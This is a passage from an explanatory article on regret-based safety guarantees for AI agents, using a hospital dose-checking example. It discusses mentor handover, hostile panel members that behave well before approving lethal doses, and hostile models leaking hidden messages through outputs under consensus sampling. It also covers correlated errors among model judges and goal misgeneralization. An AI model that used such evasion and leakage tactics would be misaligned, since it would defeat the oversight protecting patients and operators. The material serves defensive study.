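$$(1-p) \times 1 + p \times (-999) = 1 - 1000p$$

which is −1 when p is 0.2%. With L at a million, a probability of about 2 in a million is enough.

The rollouts let the agent learn what its mentors know. They have to last long enough for a mentor's strategy to pay off, so their length grows slowly with t and depends on how far ahead the agent looks. For an agent that looks roughly 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), the schedule in the proof gives:

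| Step | Chance that a rollout starts | Length of a rollout | Approximate share of steps under a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1% | 230 | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 | 4% |

The mentors' share of the actions goes to zero, but on this schedule they would take most of the actions during the first million steps. The safety trigger causes separate handovers, whose expected number is finite however long the agent runs but can be large. With L = 999 and a true world that takes 100 bits to describe, the limit on that expected number is about 7 million.

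### How well it performs

The performance theorem compares the agent with the best mentor at every step. Let h_t be everything that has happened before step t, V^τ(h_t) the true value of letting mentor τ act from then on, and V^GH(h_t) the true value of continuing with the agent. Considering only mentors that have at least some fixed chance of selection for a rollout, Ebtekar and Cohen prove

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max\Big(0,\; \max_\tau V^{\tau}(h_t) - V^{\mathrm{GH}}(h_t)\Big)^2\right] = O\big(T^{2/3} \log T\big)$$

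They also prove that, for any small ε, the expected number of steps at which the agent trails the best mentor by at least ε grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε). They summarise this as sublinear regret of order T^(2/3+ε).

The inequality limits the sum of squared gaps, and the square of a small gap is tiny. It guarantees only that the sum of the gaps themselves, which is ordinary regret, is at most about T^(5/6). Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, that limit is 100,000, compared with 10,000 for the squared gaps.

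The constants are also very large, because they grow with L². With L = 999, one term alone is 6 million times T^(2/3). The sum of squared gaps can never exceed T, so the theorem gives no useful bound until T is above 2 × 10²⁰. An actual agent might learn much faster, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The comparison always starts from the agent's own history, so unlike policy regret, it doesn't count lasting damage the agent has already done. If the agent damaged a patient's kidneys yesterday, the theorem compares it with a mentor who takes over that patient today and can't do well either. Protection against lasting harm has to come from the other theorem.

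### What it will not be the first to do

The safety theorem concerns events that a computer program can recognise from the record of the agent's actions and observations. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises event E. For some constant C,

$$L \ge 2^{K(E)+C}$$

guarantees that the optimiser never triggers E until a mentor has done so. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's result, this one does not depend on how complicated the true world is, and it holds with certainty.

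The reason is much the same as before. Some of the worlds the agent considers possible match its experience so far but give a reward of −L forever once E happens. If E has a short description, these worlds have enough weight to bring the expected value after E down to −1. The optimiser acts only when its expected value is above −1, so it chooses an action that avoids E. If E happens anyway, perhaps because a mentor caused it, the agent immediately hands control to a mentor, who can shut it down.

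"The assistant changes the audit log" may be a simple enough event for this to work. If K(E) + C is 20, an L of about a million is enough, and each further bit doubles the L required. A larger L also protects against early repetitions. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must have triggered E at least 36 times before the optimiser can trigger it.

In principle, E could be "an action that no mentor would take", which would completely answer this section's question. The program that recognises E would then have to include a description of every mentor. That is feasible if the mentors are short programs, such as simple rulebooks. But if describing the pharmacist took only 1,000 bits, L would already have to be about 10³⁰¹. The performance bound grows with L², so it would be meaningless for any imaginable run.

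### Limits of the method

Nobody can run the agent as described, because its beliefs cover every possible computer program and no computer can calculate them exactly. Cohen and Hutter showed how to restrict the beliefs to programs that finish within a time limit. This protects against events that a computer can recognise quickly, but the algorithm is still extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks, which also seem to favour simple explanations, could approximate it, but they have not yet tested this in experiments.

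The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. If a cure would be the first of its kind and no mentor could have found it, the rule that prevents a new kind of disaster may also prevent the cure. Lowering L would give the agent more freedom but would also allow more kinds of harm. More adventurous mentors could set more precedents, if someone could establish that they were safe.

Another risk is that the agent builds a successor without the same constraints. A mentor who then took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor. The safety theorem rules this out only if a short program can recognise the building of a successor and no mentor has built one before. Those conditions could be hard to meet for an agent that writes software alongside human programmers, who start new programs all the time. A quantilizer has a similar problem, because it avoids handing its work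 to a maximiser only to the extent that its reference policy would rarely do so.

Finally, the mentors must be safe in situations they did not create. A mentor may take over halfway through a treatment that the optimiser or another mentor began. Suppose one doctor always gives a patient's daily dose at 11 and another always gives it at noon. Either would be safe alone, but if the second doctor takes over at 11.30 without checking the chart, the patient gets a double dose. Because a mentor gave the extra dose, the event now has a precedent.

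## What if some reference policies are faulty or hostile?

An attacker who took over the hospital's older program could use it to make the assistant approve lethal doses. The attacker would first have the program give the right verdict on each of the first 50,000 orders. By then, an assistant that runs Hedge, tuned for 100,000 orders, will copy the program almost every time, as in the earlier example of the updated program. The program can then start approving lethal doses. Even if the audit catches every one, each reduces the program's weight by less than 1%. The pharmacist, who makes 12 errors per 1,000 orders, will have made 600 errors on the first 50,000, so the program could approve 600 lethal doses that the pharmacist would have held before Hedge gave the two equal weight. The assistant's regret would stay within Hedge's bound throughout.

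### Lying only when trusted

A hostile panel member can also do damage without waiting so long. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) studies a panel of two. An honest expert is right with a fixed probability, and a malicious one knows the right answer and tries to maximise the learner's loss. The learner uses a version of Hedge with a fixed learning rate. If the malicious expert must choose all its answers in advance, it can do little better than lie every time, and the learner soon ignores it.

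Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, let the malicious expert adapt to what has happened so far. Suppose the honest expert is right 90% of the time and every error halves an expert's weight. The malicious expert lies when it has half the total weight. The lie cuts its share to a third, so it tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores its share to a half, and then it lies again. The learner's error rate settles at 11.5%, compared with 10% for the honest expert. That is about 150 extra errors over 10,000 orders, and the excess grows in proportion to the number of orders.

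Bayraktar and colleagues proved that the extra loss per order goes to zero with the shrinking learning rate described earlier. But the attacker in the hospital example needs only a few hundred lethal doses among 100,000 orders, and does not need to raise the average loss.

### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a method that competes with the safest s of k models instead of the best scorer, and works without information about which models are safe. The paper is motivated by harm that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a deliberate security hole in a long program or an image that secretly encodes a message.

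The method needs models that can produce outputs and also report how likely they were to produce any given output. Language models can do both. Consensus sampling then works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have produced that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
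4. If the output fails this test, go back to step 1. After R failures, abstain.

Here are two possible outputs when k is 3 and s is 2:

| Output | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average of two smallest | Average of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 90% |
| Sabotaged | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000001 | 0.167 | 0.0006% |

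Model C is hostile. The sampler draws its sabotaged output in about one round in six but almost never accepts it, because the other two models would almost never have produced it. The method keeps no record of past performance, so a hostile model gains nothing by behaving well for 50,000 orders first.

The method also rejects a brilliant answer that only one model could have found. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback because that model might be malicious. Their example is a random number generator that the US standards agency NIST adopted. Years later, it turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

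### Why the risk stays low

Let p_i(y) be the probability that model i produces output y, and let p_(1)(y), p_(2)(y) and so on be the same numbers in increasing order. The chance that a given round returns y is the chance of drawing it times the chance of accepting it:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y) \;\times\; \frac{\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i(y)} \;=\; \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s} p_{(i)}(y)$$

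Now take any set U of unsafe outputs, and let S be the s models least likely to produce something in U. For each output, the s smallest probabilities cannot add up to more than the probabilities of the s models in S. Adding this up over all of U shows that one round returns an unsafe output with a probability of at most the average risk of the models in S. There are at most R rounds, so

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe output}] \;\le\; R \cdot \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i \in S} p_i(U)$$

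If two of three models each have a risk of one in a million and R is 5, the risk is at most five in a million, whatever the third model does. Picking a model at random would give a risk of one in three if the third model always produced something unsafe.

The proof covers every possible set U, so nobody has to define what is unsafe. The safest models can differ between kinds of harm. For example, models A and B might be the safest pair for insecure code, and B and C the safest pair for hidden messages.

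Someone has to choose s, however. If s is 2 but two of the three models are hostile, even the safest pair includes a hostile model, so the bound is useless. Setting s to 1 keeps the bound meaningful in that case, but it lets a single hostile model make the sampler abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the other models would produce.

The hospital could use the method on its three checkers. A checker that always gives the same verdict on an order assigns that verdict a probability of 1. With s at 2, the sampler never accepts a verdict that only one checker gives, so the attacker's program cannot get a lethal dose approved if the pharmacist and the rulebook would both hold it. In that case, with R at 5, the sampler returns "hold" 97% of the time and otherwise abstains, and the hospital can treat an abstention as a hold too.

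But if the rulebook wrongly approves an order, the program can approve it too and outvote the pharmacist. Suppose the pharmacist's 12 errors and the rulebook's 20 fall on different orders. By always matching whichever checker is wrong, the program could cause about 31 errors per 1,000 orders. The bound would allow 80, five times the honest checkers' average of 16. Consensus sampling is therefore better suited to harms that a safe policy would almost never cause, since five times the average risk would still be tiny.

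### What abstaining costs

How often the sampler abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. To calculate the overlap between two models, take the smaller of their two probabilities for each output and sum these over all outputs. The overlap is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output.

Suppose two safe models overlap by 0.2. The worst a hostile third model can do is to give zero probability to everything the safe models would produce. For each output, the two smallest probabilities are then zero and the smaller of the safe models' two. Their average is half the smaller one, so the chance of acceptance in a round is half of 0.2, or 0.1. The chance of abstaining is therefore at most 0.9^R:

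| Rounds (R) | Limit on abstention | Limit on risk, if safe models have a risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 5 in a million |
| 20 | 12% | 20 in a million |
| 44 | 1% | 44 in a million |

Kalai and colleagues proved that no other method that has to work whichever s models are safe can do better on one of these measures without doing worse on the other. The limit on abstention holds only if most of the models are safe, but the limit on risk doesn't require this.

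### A test with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues tried the method on images. They wrote 30 short prompts, such as "a lighthouse during a storm", and used the image model Janus-Pro-7B to generate pictures. Two of the three sources were ordinary copies of the model. The third used a published technique to hide a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Its 150 pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the full number from every one.

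| Method | Abstained (95% interval) | Returned a picture with a hidden number (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of source | 0% (0–12%) | 33% (17–53%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% (20–56%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 2 | 23% (10–42%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 3 | 10% (2–27%) | 0% (0–12%) |
| Consensus sampling, R = 4 | 0% (0–12%) | 0% (0–12%) |

The results fit the theory. Two identical safe sources have an overlap of 1, so the formula predicts abstention rates of about 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%, all within the intervals. But the test was easy, because real panels would not contain two copies of the same safe model, and the hostile source's pictures stood out because it assigned a probability of 1 to its own picture and 0 to everything else. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check. With 30 prompts, the results alone cannot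 rule out a failure rate of up to 12%.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The biggest practical problem is long text. Suppose that at each word, two safe models have a 10% chance of choosing a word the other would never choose, and otherwise behave identically. After 100 words, their overlap is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. Bringing the limit on abstention down to 50% would then take about 52,000 rounds, and the limit on risk would rise from one in a million to 5%. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier experiments that found very little overlap even between language models trained by the same method. They point out that differences need not compound, because a good model that starts with one style of punctuation will usually stick to it. Short answers are much easier, because a verdict of "approve" or "hold", or a chemical formula, leaves little room for harmless variation.

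The guarantee also applies to only one prompt at a time. With a limit of five in a million per prompt, the sampler could produce one unsafe output in every 200,000 prompts. Hostile models could also leak a secret gradually. Kalai and colleagues proved that they can pass at most log₂(R + 1) bits of information through each response, which is about 2.6 bits when R is 5. At that rate, they could leak a 20-digit number, which takes 67 bits, over 26 responses.

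Finally, the safe models have to be safe on the prompt in question. An attacker who plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. But some jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, work on many models at once. If a jailbreak works on every model in the panel, the sampler will return harmful outputs as readily as ordinary ones.

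### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, and proposes a variant called Reliable Consensus Sampling that always answers. The variant keeps the candidates it rejects and, after R failures, shortlists up to s candidates that had the highest chance of acceptance. For each shortlisted candidate, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models gave it, then returns the candidate with the highest total.

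This adds a second term to the risk:

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe output}] \;\le\; R \cdot (\text{average risk of the safest } s) \;+\; (1-Z)^R \rho$$

Z is the chance that a single round accepts something, and ρ is the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper argues that the extra term becomes negligible as R grows. That is true if Z is reasonably large, but Z may be close to zero on long text, and then the extra term is close to ρ.

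The extra risk can be large even with moderate overlap. Take three models, two of them safe with an overlap of 0.2 and one hostile that always produces the same unsafe output, and let R be 5. If at least four of the five draws come from the hostile model and the sampler accepts none of them, the unsafe output reaches the shortlist. It is then selected because the hostile model gives it a probability of 1. This happens about 39,000 times in a million, whereas ordinary consensus sampling would return something unsafe at most five times in a million.

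The paper tested both methods on simulated panels, with 8,000 repetitions. It recorded whether each final output came from a safe or an unsafe model:

| Setting | Method | From a safe model | From an unsafe model | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| Safe majority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1% | 16% | 83% |
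| Unsafe models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 68% | 32% | 0% |

Reliable Consensus Sampling returns far more answers from safe models, and those make up a larger share of its total. But it also returns roughly twice as many answers from unsafe models in both settings. A hospital that can pass difficult orders to a pharmacist would probably prefer abstention, while the operator of a public chatbot might not. The table also doesn't show how many outputs were harmful, because unsafe models can produce harmless outputs, which consensus sampling is designed to allow.

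### How often models make the same mistakes

Both methods rely on enough of the models being safe. People usually expect this because different teams built the models, so they should fail in different ways. Engineers had the same hope for ordinary software. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested it in 1986 by comparing independently written versions of the same program. Twenty-four versions had faults, and they failed together significantly more often than expected by chance.

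Language models have the same problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would give 33%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98% of questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

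Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this does to a panel of AI judges, which decide which of two responses is better. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ (0 for unrelated errors, 1 for identical ones), they provide about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. The results for general questions and for a safety dataset were:

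| Panel | Correlation (general / safety) | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 0.20 / 0.29 | 2.8 / 2.3 | 71% / 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 / 0.60 | 1.4 / 1.4 | 93% / 68% |
| Those three plus 3 Gemini models | 0.44 / 0.41 | 1.9 / 2.0 | 90% / 67% |
| All 11 | 0.19 / 0.25 | 3.8 / 3.1 | 92% / 71% |

Three leading models from three companies were therefore equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. On the general questions, they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing different companies did not help, since leading models from different companies were about as correlated as models from Google alone. Adding the small open-weight models made the panel much more independent and gave the best vote on the safety data, but the three leading models alone still did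 better on the general questions.

Other kinds of task show similar correlations. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three older models, including GPT-4o, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models making rough numerical estimates. At that level, 30 different models are equivalent to about 1.65 independent ones.

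Agreement between models is still useful evidence on some tasks. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave mathematics competition problems to four models from different developers and used their most common answer to choose among one model's 12 attempts. This raised accuracy from 37% to 57%, the highest possible when choosing among those attempts. All four models gave the same wrong answer on none of these problems, 3% of graduate-level science questions, and 14% of questions from a broad test with ten options each. Mathematical mistakes can lead to many different wrong answers, so models that make them are less likely to agree than models that share a misconception.

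### Choosing a more independent panel

The proof for consensus sampling doesn't assume that models fail independently, but correlation makes it less likely that enough of them are safe. Suppose each of three models has a 5% chance of having a particular hidden flaw. The chance that at least two have it is 0.7% if the flaws are independent, but at least 2.9% if their correlation is 0.56. The studies above measured mistakes on test questions, and hidden flaws might be more or less correlated. If every model has learned the same insecure way of writing code, the sampler will accept it as readily as good code, just as the hospital's checkers all approved the same dangerous drug combination.

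A hospital could test candidate models on orders with known answers and choose those that make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, suggest a way to screen models before that test. They compared pairs from 38 models by measuring how much space a file-compression program saved when it compressed both models' answers together. A large saving means the answers share many patterns. After correcting for which characters the answers used, they found that across ten unrelated tests, the most different pairs still shared more wrong answers than chance would explain, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

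A single correlation figure can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated a case in which one group of biased judges failed together. The average correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel appeared equivalent to 6.0 independent judges instead of 3.4, but its majority decisions became less reliable. A hospital that monitored only the average correlation could mistake a coordinated attack by a few panel members for an improvement.

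Consensus sampling also abstains more often when the panel is diverse, because the answers of models that differ more tend to overlap less. Kalai and colleagues suggest having several large models write short hints for one small, trusted model, which then writes every answer. The answers would overlap much more, but any flaw in the small model would affect all of them.

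## What if conditions change?

Suppose a pharmacy uses a chart to convert a drug's prescribed doses from milligrams to millilitres. Chart A is right for the first 5,000 orders. The supplier then doubles the strength of the vials, and chart A is wrong on each of the next 5,000. Chart B, written for the new vials, is wrong on the first 5,000 orders and right on the rest. An AI that uses chart A throughout makes 5,000 errors. Using chart B throughout would also produce 5,000 errors, so the AI has zero regret relative to the best fixed policy. Switching to chart B when the vials changed would have avoided every error.

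Hedge does no better. Tuned for 10,000 orders, it makes about 30 errors before the change, while it is learning that chart A is right, and about 4,970 afterwards. By the time of the change, chart B's share of the weight has fallen to about 10⁻⁵¹, and it recovers only after B gives almost 5,000 correct answers in a row. Hedge's regret is about half an error, well within its bound of 59.

### Letting the benchmark switch

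Tracking regret compares the AI with the best sequence of policies that switches at most k times:

$$\text{tracking regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\text{AI}) \;-\; \min_{\substack{i_1,\dots,i_T \\ \text{at most } k \text{ switches}}} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(\pi_{i_t})$$

With k = 1, the benchmark makes no errors in the example, so the AI that kept using chart A has a tracking regret of 5,000.

A learner could compete with this benchmark by treating every such sequence as a policy and running Hedge on all of them. Two charts and 10,000 orders give about 20,000 sequences with at most one switch, for which Hedge's bound is 223. But the number of sequences soon becomes unmanageable as k grows. Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, found a shortcut that keeps only one weight per policy. Their algorithm, Fixed Share, adds a step to Hedge. If v_i is policy i's share of the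 total weight after Hedge's usual update, the probability of following policy i at the next step is

$$p_i = (1-\alpha)\,v_i + \frac{\alpha}{N}$$

The algorithm therefore takes a small fraction α of the weight and spreads it evenly over the N policies. This keeps every policy's probability at or above α/N, so even one that has been wrong for years can regain weight quickly. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) describes the original version, in which each policy's share goes only to the others. That is equivalent to using a slightly different α.

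Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, give a bound that, for a benchmark with k switches, becomes

$$\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\ln N + k \ln\frac{N}{\alpha} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\right] + \frac{\eta T}{8}$$

The terms in the bracket account for finding the first good policy, for each switch, and for giving weight away on all the steps when nothing changes. For the two charts and one switch, the best α is about 1 in 10,000 and the bound is 241. On the actual sequence of orders, Fixed Share would make about 85 errors, about 75 of them after the change.

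This protection has a price when conditions stay the same. With those settings and no switch, the bound is 138, compared with 59 for Hedge. The bound also rises quickly with the number of changes:

| Switches in 10,000 orders | Limit on extra errors | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 241 | 2% |
| 10 | 658 | 7% |
| 100 | 1,775 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 4,441 | 44% |

The limit reaches 5,000 at about one switch every seven orders. At that point the guarantee is useless, because choosing between the charts by coin toss would do as well.

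These figures also depend on guessing the number of switches correctly when setting α. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) removes the need to guess by sharing a fraction 1/t of the weight at step t. The term for k switches inside the bracket then grows with k ln T instead of k ln(T/k). For 10 switches in 10,000 orders, that is 92 instead of 69.

### A limit on every interval

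Adaptive regret is the AI's largest regret on any interval of up to τ steps, measured against the best fixed policy for that interval. To keep it low, the AI must do nearly as well as that policy on every such interval. Hedge fails to do this on the charts, because over the last 5,000 orders it makes 4,970 more errors than chart B.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that Fixed Share, tuned for intervals of length τ, has an adaptive regret of at most

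$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{2}\,\ln(e N \tau)}$$

For the charts and intervals of 5,000 orders, this is about 160. The limit is less useful over short periods. With the hospital's three checkers and intervals of 100 orders, it is 18 errors, so the assistant described earlier would still be within it, even though it made all 14 of its errors in one night shift of 100 orders while the pharmacist made one.

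Tuning an algorithm for long intervals makes its results on short ones worse. Orabona points out that a single limit covering intervals of every length must be at least of order √T, which is meaningless for intervals of about √T steps or fewer. Over 10,000 orders, such a limit guarantees nothing useful about any particular run of 100. Strongly adaptive algorithms instead have a separate limit for each length, close to the best possible for an interval of that length. *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2015) builds one by starting a fresh copy of an ordinary learner on each of many overlapping intervals and combining the copies with weights. Regret on one of these intervals is the combination's regret relative to the copy that started there, plus that copy's own regret. Any other interval can be split into two sequences of these intervals, and the lengths in each sequence shrink so fast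 that the regrets add up to at most several times the largest one. The method needs more computation than a single learner, with about 14 copies running at once by the 10,000th order.

Sometimes no algorithm can keep regret low on intervals of every length at once. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (2022) proves this for a learner that controls a changing system and incurs regret each time it measures how the system currently behaves. Frequent measurement catches short-lived changes but adds too much regret over a long run. Over 10,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, measuring often enough for intervals of 100 steps raises total regret from about 100 to about 1,000.

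Tracking regret and adaptive regret both compare policies on the situations that actually occurred. Like external regret, they therefore omit any harm from changes the AI itself caused.

### Policies that stay silent

A rulebook for children's doses doesn't apply to an adult's order. Freund, Schapire and colleagues let such policies abstain in *Using and combining predictors that specialize*. A policy is "awake" when it gives a verdict and "asleep" otherwise, and the method is usually called sleeping experts. At each step, the learner chooses only among the awake policies. It then updates their weights as usual and rescales them to keep their combined weight unchanged, while the sleeping policies keep the weights they had.

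Suppose the pharmacist has a weight of 0.5, the general rulebook 0.3 and the children's rulebook 0.2. The children's rulebook doesn't apply to an adult's order, so the assistant copies the pharmacist with probability 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. If the general rulebook is wrong and an error halves a weight, rescaling the two weights so that they still total 0.8 gives the pharmacist about 0.62 and the general rulebook about 0.18. The children's rulebook stays at 0.2 because orders outside its field don't change its weight.

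This setting may have no single best policy, because perhaps none is awake at every step. Freund and colleagues therefore compare the learner with the best fixed mixture of policies, using whichever members are awake at each step. A mixture can consist of one policy, in which case the comparison covers only the steps when that policy was awake.

*Advancing subgroup fairness via sleeping experts* (2019) uses this to protect groups of people by adding copies of the reference policies that are active only for members of a given group. The regret for that group is then of order √(T_g ln N), where T_g is the number of steps that involve its members. Suppose 1,000 of the hospital's 100,000 orders are for children. Hedge's bound for three checkers is 234 extra errors, which could all be on children's orders. If the hospital adds a children-only copy of each checker, the bound for children is about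 42, ignoring constants.

When the learner sees only the result of its own choice, advisers who rarely give advice get less protection. *Near-optimal Per-Action Regret Bounds for Sleeping Bandits* (2024) gives an algorithm with a regret bound of order √(TK ln N), the same as EXP4's when every adviser always gives advice. With 10,000 patients (T), 10 treatments (K) and three advisers (N), the bound is about 330, so it guarantees nothing about an adviser who gave advice on only 300 patients.

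Someone also has to decide when each policy should be awake. *Contribution of expert aggregation to temperature prediction part II* (2025), which combines weather forecasts in this way, links sleeping experts to tracking regret, but only if the best forecaster at each moment is awake. A children's rulebook is no help if it is asleep for a drug it handles well, and it may do harm if it is awake for a drug its writers had never heard of.

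### When no reference policy knows what to do

All these methods assume that at least one member of the panel is competent at each moment. Suppose a new class of drug arrives, and over 1,000 orders the pharmacist makes 300 errors, the rulebook 450 and the older program 500. An assistant that makes 304 errors has a regret of 4 and passes the hospital's test. Fixed Share would not help, because the panel has no good member to switch to. The regret bound still holds, but it does not show whether patients are safe.

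People and written rules tend to fail differently when conditions change. If a drug's vials become twice as strong, a rule that allows up to 10 ml will allow twice the intended dose, and its output will look normal. A pharmacist may notice the new label and call the manufacturer, or may treat the new drug like a similar, familiar one. Pharmacists with the same training could easily make the same mistake, so adding more of them to the panel might not help much.

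If every policy detects the problem and abstains, the sleeping-experts guarantee covers none of these orders, and the assistant could do anything on them without adding to its regret. The hospital needs an absolute limit on errors and a separate rule for this case, such as holding the order. Handing control to a mentor in new situations, as Golden Handcuffs does, helps only if the mentor can handle them.

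### Training for the worst case

Developers can also prepare an AI for change before they deploy it. If θ is an environment the AI might face and V(π, θ) is what policy π earns there on average, minimax regret training looks for the policy that solves

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta}\,\Big(\max_{\pi'} V(\pi',\theta) - V(\pi,\theta)\Big)$$

The benchmark is now the best achievable policy in each environment, and the AI's score is its largest gap to that benchmark across all environments.

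The idea entered reinforcement learning through unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A teacher program designs environments, called levels, and a student trains on them. The teacher's reward is the student's regret, which the original method estimates by comparing the student with a second agent on the same level. An impossible level yields no regret, because no agent can do better there, so the teacher learns to build levels that are hard but solvable. If neither the teacher nor the student can improve further, the student can solve every solvable level, provided the rewards meet certain conditions.

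*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) applies this to a failure in which an AI remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. In the paper's main example, a simulated mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. During training the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so going to the corner earns almost as much as going to the cheese. The mouse may therefore learn to go to the corner, and nobody will notice until the cheese is somewhere else.

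Ordinary training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of mazes, so it can produce a mouse that always runs to the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere. Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, and the total reward in a maze lies between 0 and 1. This mouse loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the optimum may produce it. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of mazes after deployment, and the mouse loses 0.8 in each of them, its average loss rises to 0.72.

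Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that minimax regret training rules this out. The smallest possible worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that sees the whole maze can act optimally in each one. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in its worst maze. Its average regret over any mix of mazes can't be higher than that, so it falls at most ε short of the optimum whatever mix it meets after deployment. They also proved the converse, that any policy that stays within ε of the optimum on every mix must have a worst-case regret within ε of the minimum.

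### What happened in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three kinds of maze. They set the share of training mazes that distinguished the true goal from the tempting one at zero, or at values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

| Task | Usual training maze | Maze that reveals the wrong goal | Share of revealing mazes that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
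| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

In the last task only opening chests earns a reward, and a mouse with the wrong goal wastes time collecting keys it doesn't need.

The experiments compared ordinary training with two regret-based methods. One stores the mazes with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored mazes. In the corner task, every regret-based method learned the right goal when 1% of mazes were revealing, and some needed fewer. The strongest combination was ACCEL with exact regret, which a separate program calculated by solving each maze. It still worked in all three tasks when only 1 maze in 100,000 was revealing.

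Developers rarely have such a program. The more realistic estimate compares the student's current score with the highest score it has reached in that maze. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests. A student seldom gets a high score by luck when chests are scarce, so the estimate understated how much better the student could have done. The methods also failed when revealing mazes were too rare to find. When the share of revealing mazes was zero, ACCEL succeeded only if its random changes could create them.

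The theorem also has conditions that may be hard to meet outside a maze. The reward has to be right in rare situations, where Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect designers to make mistakes. The guarantee covers only environments in the training space, so training in a hospital simulator that never changes the strength of a vial offers no protection against such a change.

Hidden information weakens the result further. Suppose an unconscious patient has one of two conditions, each fatal without a different drug, and no test can tell them apart. A doctor who knew the condition would always save the patient, but an AI can only minimise its worst-case regret by tossing a coin, which gives a regret of 0.5. Since its worst-case regret can't go below 0.5, the criterion permits a regret of up to 0.5 on ordinary patients too. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* describes how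 training then stalls because the teacher keeps choosing levels where no improvement is possible. It proposes a stricter criterion under which the policy keeps improving on other levels.

### Newer work on regret and goals

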